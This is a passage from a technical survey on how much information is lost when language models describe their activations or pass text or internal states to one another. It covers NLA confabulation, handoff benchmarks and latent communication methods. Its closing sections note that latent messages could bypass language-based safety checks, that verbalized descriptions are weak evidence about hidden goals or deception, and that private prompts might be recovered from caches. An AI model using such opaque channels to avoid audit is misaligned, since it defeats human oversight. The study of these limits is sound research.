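The examples used to warm-start an NLA still affect its descriptions after reinforcement learning. Denamganaï cites a robustness experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers warm-started an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an NLA with the usual start. But an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the usual NLA. Reinforcement learning had raised the first percentage only slightly, from 0.08%, and had lowered the second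 from 21%. Both NLAs reconstructed activations well, even though the judge found few of their claims plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims. This should help when errors vary across tokens, because a verbalizer that invents a new name each time is unlikely to repeat one by chance. It doesn't help readers filter out errors that the verbalizer makes consistently. In the experiments on models trained to conceal a word, for example, "book" appeared in descriptions of every model, whatever its secret word was.

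### Lost in the text or never in the activation

A detail may be missing from the text because the verbalizer dropped it or because the activation never held it. Dingeto calls the first a readout gap and the second a storage gap, and a better verbalizer could close only the readout gap.

Dingeto tested how much reconstruction depends on specific facts by altering 1,517 claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. Rewording a description also did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor was relying on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

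Dingeto attributes most of this to what the activations store. Linear probes on the same activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general subject with about 18%, after correcting for chance. But a linear probe's low accuracy can't establish that a fact is absent, and Dingeto also found that the model's own output layer could use some of these specifics to predict the next token.

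In the artificial setting, probes recovered some facts 55–72% of the time, but the NLA's text stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

The source of the loss is less certain in Denamganaï's lineups. The descriptions came from one activation at the end of each conversation, and the details that distinguished the rivals may have been at earlier positions. Even the linear probe, which used that activation directly, gained only 17% against close rivals, so the activation may have contained little for the verbalizer to describe. The hint test is better evidence of loss in the text, because the probe and the verbalizer used the same activation and only the probe recovered the hint's effect.

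### Rewarding more than one good guess

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reward. In standard training, the reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation. Suppose four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as without the description. Standard training therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for this information.

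Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it using the description. If the noisy version lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right. Flow-NLA rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help in this way at many noise levels. In this example, the reward for "horizontal" is about one bit, as it should be for a description that halves the possibilities.

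The new reward lowered the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Released NLA (%) | Standard training, repeated (%) | Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | not tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Writing defects also fell, from 1.4–1.6 per description to 0.8–1.0. Judges could classify the source text about as accurately as before. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved for Gemma but got worse for the other two models.

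Most claims still lacked support, because the reward measures how well a description helps recover the activation, without comparing the description with the source. The relabeling argument applies here too, because a reconstructor that removes noise can undo a consistent swap of words as easily as one that makes a single guess.

### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose only because the verbalizer reorganized its sentences, and a separate audit found no improvement.

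The method that worked, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. While the model trains on ordinary text, small linear classifiers learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training adjusts the model to make those predictions easier, which is called decodability supervision. In the artificial setting, new NLAs then produced text that gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

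On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, RECAP narrowed the storage gap more than the readout gap. New probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. Of the context words that a new NLA named, 44–46% were correct, up from about 6%. A probe that found the same share of the words present was correct about 80% of the time, and changing the reconstructor did not close this difference.

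Dingeto therefore recommends using probes to check the NLA's claims. With RECAP, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto then replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing the changes that least harmed the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim, but with RECAP the probe still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP.

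This protection covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and the probe was no better than usual on other words. Developers also have to build RECAP into training, so it can't help with a finished model unless they change its weights. RECAP makes the chosen facts readable but doesn't show that the model uses them. When Dingeto altered the activations that held these facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

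### Checking what a state does

Šekrst and Geld propose stricter rules for using descriptions. In their hypothetical example, a description ties a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The first part identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so a false explanation in the second could leave the score unchanged.

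They suggest that researchers report the two parts separately and treat explanations as hypotheses until an independent test supports them. Researchers can test an explanation by editing it, as in the rhyme experiment with "rabbit" and "mouse". If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the explanation. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and check whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts.

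Šekrst and Geld also want every NLA to come with its measured rate of false claims about the source text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check. They would require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, so an exploratory study could use untested explanations but a safety audit could not.

These rules would make unsupported claims easier to spot but would not make the verbalizer more accurate. They are hardest to apply to hidden goals and strategic deception, where there is usually no independent record of what the model was doing.

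## What a receiving model recovers from another model's text

When one model passes information to another in ordinary text, researchers can measure how much is lost by comparing the receiver's results when it gets only the message with its results when it gets everything the sender had. This comparison doesn't show where the loss arose.

### Three ways to lose one fact

Suppose one model summarizes 100 long medical records, each of which mentions a penicillin allergy once. A second model, the receiver, uses each summary to choose an antibiotic. For simplicity, assume that the receiver avoids penicillin only when it uses the information about the allergy.

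| Test | Passed, out of 100 | Loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The record states the allergy | 100 | |
| The sender names the allergy when asked | 90 | 10 not extracted |
| The summary states the allergy | 70 | 20 extracted but not written |
| The receiver avoids penicillin | 60 | 10 written but not used |

A stronger sender might find the 10 allergies that this one missed. Telling the sender to list every allergy might recover the 20 it left out. A stronger receiver or clearer wording might help with the 10 that the receiver didn't use.

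Questioning the sender can make its extraction look better than it was, because the question may prompt it to find something it overlooked while summarizing. A fixed grader can instead check what the summaries state. To measure how well the receiver uses a fact, researchers look only at summaries that contain it.

They also need the receiver's score with the full record. If the receiver avoids penicillin in 85 cases when it has that record, the handoff accounts for 25 of the 40 failures.

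Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, divide the loss differently:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{externalization}} + L_{\text{absorption}} + L_{\text{closure}}$$

Externalization covers everything that fails to reach the message, so it combines the first two losses in the example. Absorption is content the receiver fails to take in, and closure is content it takes in but does not turn into the right action. The paper proves that none of these three losses can be negative if the receiver first forms an internal estimate of what it needs to know and then acts on that estimate.

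### Summaries and the questions they answer

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied pairs of models in which a small "compressor" summarizes a document and a "predictor" answers a question from the summary. They estimated the mutual information between documents and summaries by checking how well each summary fits its own document compared with the others. With $N$ documents $d_1, \dots, d_N$, a summary $z$ of document $d_i$ gets the score

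$$\text{score}(z) = \log\frac{N\,p(z\mid d_i)}{p(z\mid d_1) + \dots + p(z\mid d_N)}$$

The estimate averages the scores of all the summaries and cannot exceed $\log N$. With 20 medical records, the maximum is about 4.3 bits, which a summary could reach by giving only the patient's name, without mentioning the allergy. The estimate therefore rewards identifying the source, which the lineups of chatbot conversations showed to be easier than conveying its details. The estimate reached its maximum on clinical records for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma 3 compressors, so it could not measure any further improvement.

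Accuracy on questions about the source is more informative. On the clinical records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one made accuracy 1.6 times as high and summaries 4.6 times shorter. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12%. Asking for summaries of three, six or nine sentences barely changed accuracy.

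But the compressor was given the question before it wrote the summary, so it could often answer it without the predictor. Of the errors that He and colleagues traced to compressors, 36% involved a summary with a wrong answer, 33% a summary with no answer, and 30% a summary that lacked necessary details. These categories don't distinguish facts the compressor missed from facts it picked up but left out. The predictor's size might matter more if the compressor had to summarize without knowing the question.

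### When the full context is a poor baseline

With compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the pairs beat GPT-4o by 4 percentage points, even though GPT-4o read the full clinical records. The summaries had made the information in the records easier to use.

Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect on ContextBench, which tests finding relevant code. The receiver was Qwen3.5-9B, and messages had at most 128 tokens. ToolSandbox tests the use of software tools.

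| What the receiver gets | ContextBench accuracy (%) | ToolSandbox accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 63.3 | 88.9 |
| The sender's full context | 29.4 | 90.3 |
| A message from another copy of the 9B model | 56.5 | 91.7 |
| A message from an 80B model | 77.5 | 65.3 |

On ContextBench, the receiver did worse with the full context than with no message, so its full-context score cannot serve as an upper bound. Shortening the context helped, but the receiver did better than with no message only when the larger sender wrote the messages. Much of that benefit probably came from the larger model's own work on the problem. On ToolSandbox, messages from the same sender made the receiver's performance worse, although that result comes from only 72 steps.

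*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to correct the baseline. Researchers take the log-loss of work that starts from the summary, subtract the log-loss of work that starts from the full context, and add back the loss caused by the longer context's length. If both losses are 0.5 and the extra length accounts for 0.2 of the full-context loss, the handoff tax is 0.2, even though performance looks equal.

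Comparisons between single models and teams also have to match the amount of reasoning, because teams often use more. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model and several kinds of team the same maximum number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8%, and a team whose models passed work along in sequence averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6% and 38.7%, but a team whose models debated reached 42.0%.

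Tran and Kiela explain the single model's lead with the data-processing inequality, which guarantees better answers only for an ideal reader. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument holds only if reasoning budgets are equal and the single model doesn't get worse with longer contexts. Tran and Kiela saw the limit themselves when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones and the sequential team did better.

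In their error analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly alone but incorrectly as a sequential team. In 23 of these cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

### Evidence spread across a group

Hidden-profile tasks test whether a group brings out facts that only one member knows. The facts everyone knows favor a wrong option, while the members' private facts together point to the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), social psychologists introduced these tasks in 1985, and a later meta-analysis found that people mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

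Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that one destination lies across a bridge, another through a tunnel and a third up a hill whose walking trails are blocked. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has stopped it. Together, these facts leave the driveway up the hill as the way out.

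Across 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given every fact. Human groups also did badly on three of the tasks, reaching 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people given all the information.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the lost accuracy came from agents leaving facts out of their messages. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective and gave 46.7% accuracy on three tasks. A short protocol worked better, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option. With it, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks.

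The size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary teamwork. Li and colleagues screened most of the tasks, keeping only those where GPT-4.1 agents usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed without them. The single agent also answers without a discussion, so the two conditions use different numbers of tokens.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, confirmed that facts are lost early. They gave a separate model the transcript of a HiddenBench discussion and asked it to decide. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when given no notes and 89.7% when given every fact. Agents had stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, according to a string-matching program that could miss paraphrases. The prompt had also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which left little room for evidence. Asking agents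 to state their evidence first raised accuracy by 31 points for Llama 3.1 8B but made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

Complete notes can still mislead the receiver. Imel and colleagues wrote new tasks that controlled which agents held each fact, then gave the deciding model every fact with tags showing which agents had stated it. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. The model gave more weight to facts that several agents had repeated, although those agents had all received the facts from the researchers.

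### Messages passed down a chain

Small losses can add up when text passes through many models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied this by having models repeatedly translate documents through other languages and back. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) instead counted the facts that survived when a 195-word news article with 26 marked details passed through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longer than hedges and supporting evidence. Asking for a final version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

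But the instruction at each step was to share "the important parts", so a model that dropped the percentage of undecided residents was following the prompt. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told models to pass on the complete message and found far less loss. Each message contained twelve facts, and after six steps a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of them in every format tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B preserved only 61–82%. The same strong model graded all the messages, so the difference came from the relaying.

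Format mattered more for the weak model. Its first message preserved 96% of the facts when it was told to write prose and keep every detail, and 80% when it wrote JSON, a structured data format. Over the next five steps, the prose lost 14.5 points and the JSON only 4.7. But structure didn't correct mistakes. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through a chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of chains.

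Counting the facts that survive works when the first message states them, but it cannot show what the sender failed to work out. To test for this, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, designed 56 small text games with hidden rules. A 300-character note can state all the rules of any one of these games, and models that receive such a note nearly always do well. Liu compared one agent that played a game eight times with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next.

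All six models learned less in the chain. Two intermediate conditions show why. These are the scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, over the last four rounds of the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What an agent has to go on | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of every earlier round | 3.47 |
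| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own experience of every earlier round | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points. Changing agents accounts for −0.05, compressing the record once for 0.82, and compressing repeatedly for 1.82. Choosing the worst ten games exaggerates the total. Across all 56 games, the loss was 0.64, and notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

Liu concludes that writers left out rules mainly because they had not worked them out. A rule that takes several rounds to discover is hard to see after only one, and the loss almost vanished in games that the model could solve within two rounds. But Liu graded the notes without questioning their writers, so a writer that knew a rule but omitted it would look the same as one that never found it. Asking writers the same questions as the graders would distinguish these cases.

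### Working back to the prompt

Another way to measure what a text reveals is to reconstruct the prompt that produced it. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the model's token probabilities over several generation steps. In one case, this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens by searching for inputs that would produce the observed logits, which requires the model's weights. They write that no existing method works reliably from output text or logits alone.

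Printed text reveals less about the prompt because many prompts lead to similar replies. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, therefore trained a model to predict each previous token and sampled several prompts that could have produced a reply. Nikolaou and colleagues showed with SipIt that internal states leave much less doubt about the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports exact recovery of 97.5% of test passages from web text. These studies used different models and prompts, so their percentages don't measure how much information is lost from one stage to the next.

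Exact recovery is also the wrong target for most handoffs between models. If a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has and passes on only the answer "8", the receiving model can't reconstruct the question, but it has lost nothing if all it needs is the number of legs. Reconstruction is better suited to measuring how much private text a model's outputs leak.

### Length, shared background and the receiver

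Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, used tasks simple enough to calculate what each message could convey. In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. Whatever each agent sees, it correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. Sharing their observations would give them one bit of information, enough to tell whether the connectors match, but sharing only their probabilities gives them none. In a fuller version with several product features, sending the specifications gave 60 right answers out of 60, while combining the agents' probabilities gave 44, and better-calibrated senders would not have raised that number.

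Shared background can make a short message sufficient. In another task, one agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other knew which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct. When both agents knew which entry mattered, or the second agent named it first, all 100 were correct. A compact code that fit the whole manual into 64 tokens also gave 50 correct answers out of 50.

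A message can also be complete but hard to use. When the manual had 1,024 entries, the whole coded table fitted into 256 tokens, yet Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found the right entry in all 25 when its reasoning limit was raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The sample is small, but since the message was complete, all three errors came from the receiver. A comparison that matched only the number of tokens sent would have missed the extra reasoning needed to read them.

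To isolate the receiver's effect on more realistic tasks, Xie and colleagues gave the same messages to eight models. On ContextBench, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 identified the right piece of code almost equally often (73.2% and 74.1%). But DeepSeek-R1 chose both the right code and the right action 73.1% of the time, while GLM-5 did so only 38.2% of the time. Some receivers chose to read a file when the expected action was to edit it. Reading before editing can be sensible, so scoring a single step may count caution as a failure to use the message.

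Repeating finished work is a clearer error. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes receivers that repeated an operation even though the message correctly recorded it as complete. Researchers who checked only the message would miss this error, so they also have to look at what the receiver does next.

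## Sending internal states instead of text

If text leaves out information that a receiver could use, the receiver should do better when it gets the sender's internal states directly. Researchers have built this kind of latent communication by sending averaged token embeddings, activations or KV caches. Language models are trained to take tokens as input, so each method also needs a way to make the sender's states usable by the receiver.

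### Blends of tokens

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, introduced CIPHER, which keeps the probabilities that a model normally discards when it picks a token. At each step $t$, the sender computes the probability $p_{t,i}$ of every token $i$ in the vocabulary. It then averages the tokens' embeddings $e_i$, the starting vectors that a model looks up for its input, with those probabilities as weights:

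$$\bar{e}_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e_i$$

Suppose the sender assigns probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29% to "8", "6" and "4". Greedy decoding would send "8", but CIPHER sends 0.39 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.32 times that of "6" and 0.29 times that of "4". The sender also takes this blend as its own next input, and it stops when the token nearest the blend is the end-of-reply token. The blends then go into the receiver's prompt in place of the embeddings of a text message. Both models need the same vocabulary. If their embeddings differ, the sender's probabilities are used to weight the receiver's embeddings, so that the blends are in the receiver's embedding space.

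In one test, two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated each question over three rounds. On arithmetic, they reached 85.0% accuracy with CIPHER and 81.1% with text. On GSM8K, they reached 66.0% and 64.8%. That gap is two or three questions out of 200, which is smaller than the variation between runs of the text debate. Using blends only where the model was unsure worked about as well as using them everywhere, but using them only where it was confident made the debate much worse. The probabilities that text discards therefore seem to contain something useful, though the benefit is small. CIPHER messages are no shorter than text, because the sender produces one vector for every token it would have written.

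### Activations

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, sent a single activation from one model to another instead of text. They ran the sender up to layer 26 and took the activation at the last token of its prompt. They then ran the receiver to the same layer, replaced its last-token activation with the sender's, and let it generate an answer. For models with different internal spaces, they could first apply a linear map trained on 3,072 ordinary sentences.

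In a location game, the sender reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. In an investment game, the sender has news about several companies, and the receiver has to choose one. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

| What the receiver gets | Location game (%) | Investment game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 54.3 |
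| A text message | 77.0 | 85.7 |
| One activation | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| The sender's prompt | 86.0 | 100.0 |

The activation recovered most of what the text message lost, but the sender could have avoided that loss by copying its short prompt into the message. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 by comparing accuracy on these same games across all pairs of layers up to the thirtieth, which favors the activation.

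They then used questions that both models could read, and sent activations from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B. Identical copies reading the same question would have had identical activations, so sending them would have added nothing. The text baseline was a debate in which both models answered and then revised their answers. Sending activations beat the debate on 48 of MMLU's 57 subjects and used less than a quarter of the computation. On GSM8K, the debate scored 75%, sending activations scored 64%, and the 8B model alone scored 60%. Some of the MMLU gains may come from better formatting, since the 8B model alone scored 20% on professional law, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

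In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent a whole sequence of activations. The sender writes a plan, and their method, Interlat, saves the last-layer activation from which the sender predicted each token. A small trained adapter network rescales these activations and places them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input. The receiver also trains on the task. Its loss falls when it predicts differently given activations from another task, and when its predictions stay close to those it would make from the plan's text.

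The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver:

| What the receiver gets | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the whole plan | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| The plan as text, in Interlat's setup | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| The plan as text, after fine-tuning on such plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| No message, in Interlat's setup | 62.1 | 62.2 |
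| No message, after fine-tuning without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Eight activations from a trained sender | 66.4 | 60.5 |

On seen tasks, Interlat leads text by 6.2 points in its own setup, but it leads the fine-tuned text model by 3.3. On unseen tasks, it leads that model by only 0.5 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned text model did better overall (38.4% vs. 36.9%), although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

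Full-length messages save no writing time, because the sender has to generate the plan to produce the activations. Du and colleagues therefore trained a sender to feed its last-layer activation back as its next input, which yields a short message without text. They report a speed-up of up to 24 times, from 9.19 seconds for a full message to 0.39 seconds for eight activations from a sender without this training. The trained sender took 0.20 seconds, but on unseen tasks the receiver did no better with its eight activations than with no message.

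StateBridge, the method that Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *StateBridge*, needs no training. It takes the last-layer activations at the last 64 tokens of a written message. In Qwen3-4B, these vectors are about 140 times as long as token embeddings and lie in a different region of the space. The software has the tokens that belong to the activations, so it can compute the rotation that best lines the activations up with those tokens' embeddings. If $S$ holds the activations and $R$ the embeddings, both centered and rescaled, the rotation is

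$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert SQ - R \rVert^2$$

A rotation preserves the distances and angles between the rescaled activations, which contain more information than the chosen tokens. StateBridge then restores the scale of the embeddings, shortens each vector to the length of a typical embedding, moves it 30% of the way toward the nearest token's embedding, and puts the result in front of the receiver's prompt. When Peng and colleagues replaced the rotation with ordinary linear regression, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.9%. Sending text gave 78.9%, so activations beat text only when translated with the rotation.

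### KV caches

A KV cache covers every layer and position, so it is usually the largest of these messages. LatentMAS passes caches between copies of one model, so they need no translation. According to *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), the sender reads its prompt and then feeds its last-layer activation back as its next input instead of writing text. Each such step adds keys and values to the cache, and the original LatentMAS study reported the best results with 40 to 80 steps. The receiver starts from this cache as if it had processed those positions itself. Cache-to-Cache (Fu et al., 2025) adds two trained modules, a projector that converts the sender's cache and another that merges the result into the receiver's.

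Peng and colleagues compared the channels in a team of four copies of one model. The first copy planned, the second criticized, the third refined and the fourth answered. The table gives average scores on tests of math, science, medicine and programming, using five tests for the first two models and eight for the others.

| Model | Alone | Team with text | Team with LatentMAS | Team with StateBridge |
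|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |

Text still scored higher on some tests, such as GSM8K with Qwen3-32B (92.4% versus 90.2% for StateBridge). LatentMAS did far worse than text on OLMo3. Peng and colleagues suggest that differences in layer structure break compatibility, but the sender and receiver were copies of the same model, so a mismatch between them cannot be the cause.

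The size of a message doesn't reliably predict how useful it is. *J-Comm* (2026) tested three of these methods on competition math, with Qwen3-8B as both sender and receiver. StateBridge, which sends at most 64 activations, reached 93.2% accuracy. LatentMAS, which sends a whole cache, reached 86.8%, and CIPHER reached 84.2%.

### Other reasons for a better score

A receiver can do better with internal states than with text for reasons unrelated to what is lost when those states are turned into text. For example, a KV cache can cover the sender's prompt as well as its later work. *LatCom* (2026), which compresses what senders pass on in teams like these, keeps important prompt tokens in the compressed cache. If a model that summarized medical records passed on its cache instead of the summary, the receiver would in effect get the records. A fair comparison would then give the text receiver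 both the records and the summary.

On most of these benchmarks, every model already sees the question, so sending the prompt adds little. But this also means the sender has no facts that the receiver lacks. It can pass on only work that an identical receiver could redo, so a gain may come from saving the receiver that work, even if nothing was hard to put into words.

Text can also be a weak baseline because the messages lower accuracy. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B scored 86.0% alone, 77.0% in a team that used text and 87.3% in a team that used StateBridge. Most of StateBridge's 10-point lead over text therefore comes from avoiding the 9-point drop that text caused.

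Training the link gives activations another advantage over text. Interlat's receiver had thousands of training steps to learn to read activations. In the same setup, the receiver that got the plan as text did worse on seen tasks than a separately fine-tuned model that got no plan, which suggests this text baseline was poor.

Computation and scoring often differ too, and not always in favor of internal states. Ramesh and Li's debate used more than four times as much computation as their activation method, which may be why the debate scored higher on GSM8K. But on biography writing, they averaged the debate's score over both models and scored only the stronger model for the activation method.

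A message can even help when it is about the wrong question. Zhang and Emu gave LatentMAS receivers no message, the real message, or a message about another question from the same test. If $U$ is accuracy, then

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The last term is the value of content about the question itself. The effects, in percentage points, were:

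| Test and model | Real message | Message about another question | Content about this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On MATH-500, messages about a different problem still produced more than half of the improvement, possibly because receivers had to finish within 2,048 tokens and anything that shortened their reasoning would have helped. Zhang and Emu also had receivers generate a message for themselves with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the 4B model, receivers scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with their own, though the difference could be due to chance. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, they scored 10 points higher with the sender's message. Each test used only 40 to 100 questions, and none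 included text messages.

Interlat does better on this kind of check. When the receiver got activations from another task, its success rate on seen tasks fell to 61.4%, about the same as with no message. However, Interlat's training had rewarded the receiver for reacting differently to mismatched activations.

### A comparison that would isolate the loss

To measure what text loses, researchers would need a task in which only the sender has certain facts, such as the contents of a medical record. The sender would read the record and write one message. The researchers would save the activations at the tokens of that message and leave out those for the prompt. They would then test the same receiver with:

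- no message
- the text
- the activations
- the text and the activations
- the sender's full prompt
- text or activations from another patient's record

The text and activation conditions would get the same training examples, the same search for good settings, and the same limits on tokens and computation. The most informative result would be how much better the receiver predicts with both text and activations than with text alone. This improvement, measured in bits, is the conditional usable information. Researchers could repeat the test with longer messages. If a longer message closed the gap, the sender could have put the missing information in text.

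A study by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Final Accuracy*, comes close in some respects. Three copies of Qwen3-4B answered each question independently, and the researchers fixed those answers. A receiver then reconsidered its answer after a message from another copy, under the same instructions for every channel. Li and colleagues measured how often wrong receivers corrected their answers when the sender was right, and how often right receivers kept theirs when the sender was wrong. On medical exam questions, the results were:

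| Message | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers kept (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 98.3 | 52.6 |
| The sender's answer only | 38.8 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Full text | 80.2 | 42.2 | 61.2 |
| StateBridge | 54.3 | 71.6 | 62.9 |
| LatentMAS | 69.8 | 32.8 | 51.3 |

A receiver that never changed its answer would average 50%, as would one that always copied the sender. Full text and StateBridge had similar averages, and their estimated accuracies on the whole test were 70.9% and 71.1%. Each had the higher average on two of four tests. Receivers changed their answers less often with StateBridge than with full text, perhaps because the activations conveyed less.

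The ranking of the channels also depended on the receiver's instructions. When Li and colleagues told receivers to check the sender's claims and then their own reasoning before deciding, LatentMAS's average on the medical questions rose to 61.2% and StateBridge's fell to 56.5%, while full text stayed at about 62%. These results show no sign of a large, general loss from using text. But the channels used different amounts of computation, and because every model had the question, the study cannot show what happens when the sender has private information.

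### Text, linked states or one model

Engineers can combine several capabilities in one system by having separate models exchange text, linking the models through internal states, or using one shared model. Text may lose information, but people can read it, search it for mistakes and keep it as a record. It also lets a developer replace one model with another from a different company. Liu recommends text where people must oversee the work or organizations must connect their systems. Internal states suit intermediate steps between tightly coupled models that share an internal space and must respond quickly.

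When models exchange internal states, the record of the exchange consists of vectors. An auditor can look up the nearest token to each of CIPHER's blends, but this discards the extra information the blend carried. A verbalizer could describe activations in words, but when Lek and colleagues checked such descriptions, most of the claims lacked support. StateBridge and full-length Interlat also produce a written message that the system could save, but the receiver might act on content that is only in the activations. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages could be used to get around safety mechanisms that work on language. Someone with the model's weights might also be able to reconstruct a private prompt from a cache.

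A model can be trained to use activations from a model in a different family. A Llama receiver trained on activations from a Qwen sender succeeded on 71.4% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, compared with 70.8% for a Llama model trained on text plans. But the receiver was trained on that particular sender's activations, so replacing or updating the sender could mean retraining the receiver.

One shared model avoids the handoff, and in Tran and Kiela's tests it did about as well as, or better than, teams with the same reasoning budget. However, developers cannot replace one of its skills separately or easily limit private data to certain parts of the work. Auditors can inspect only the reasoning the model writes, because there are no messages between components.

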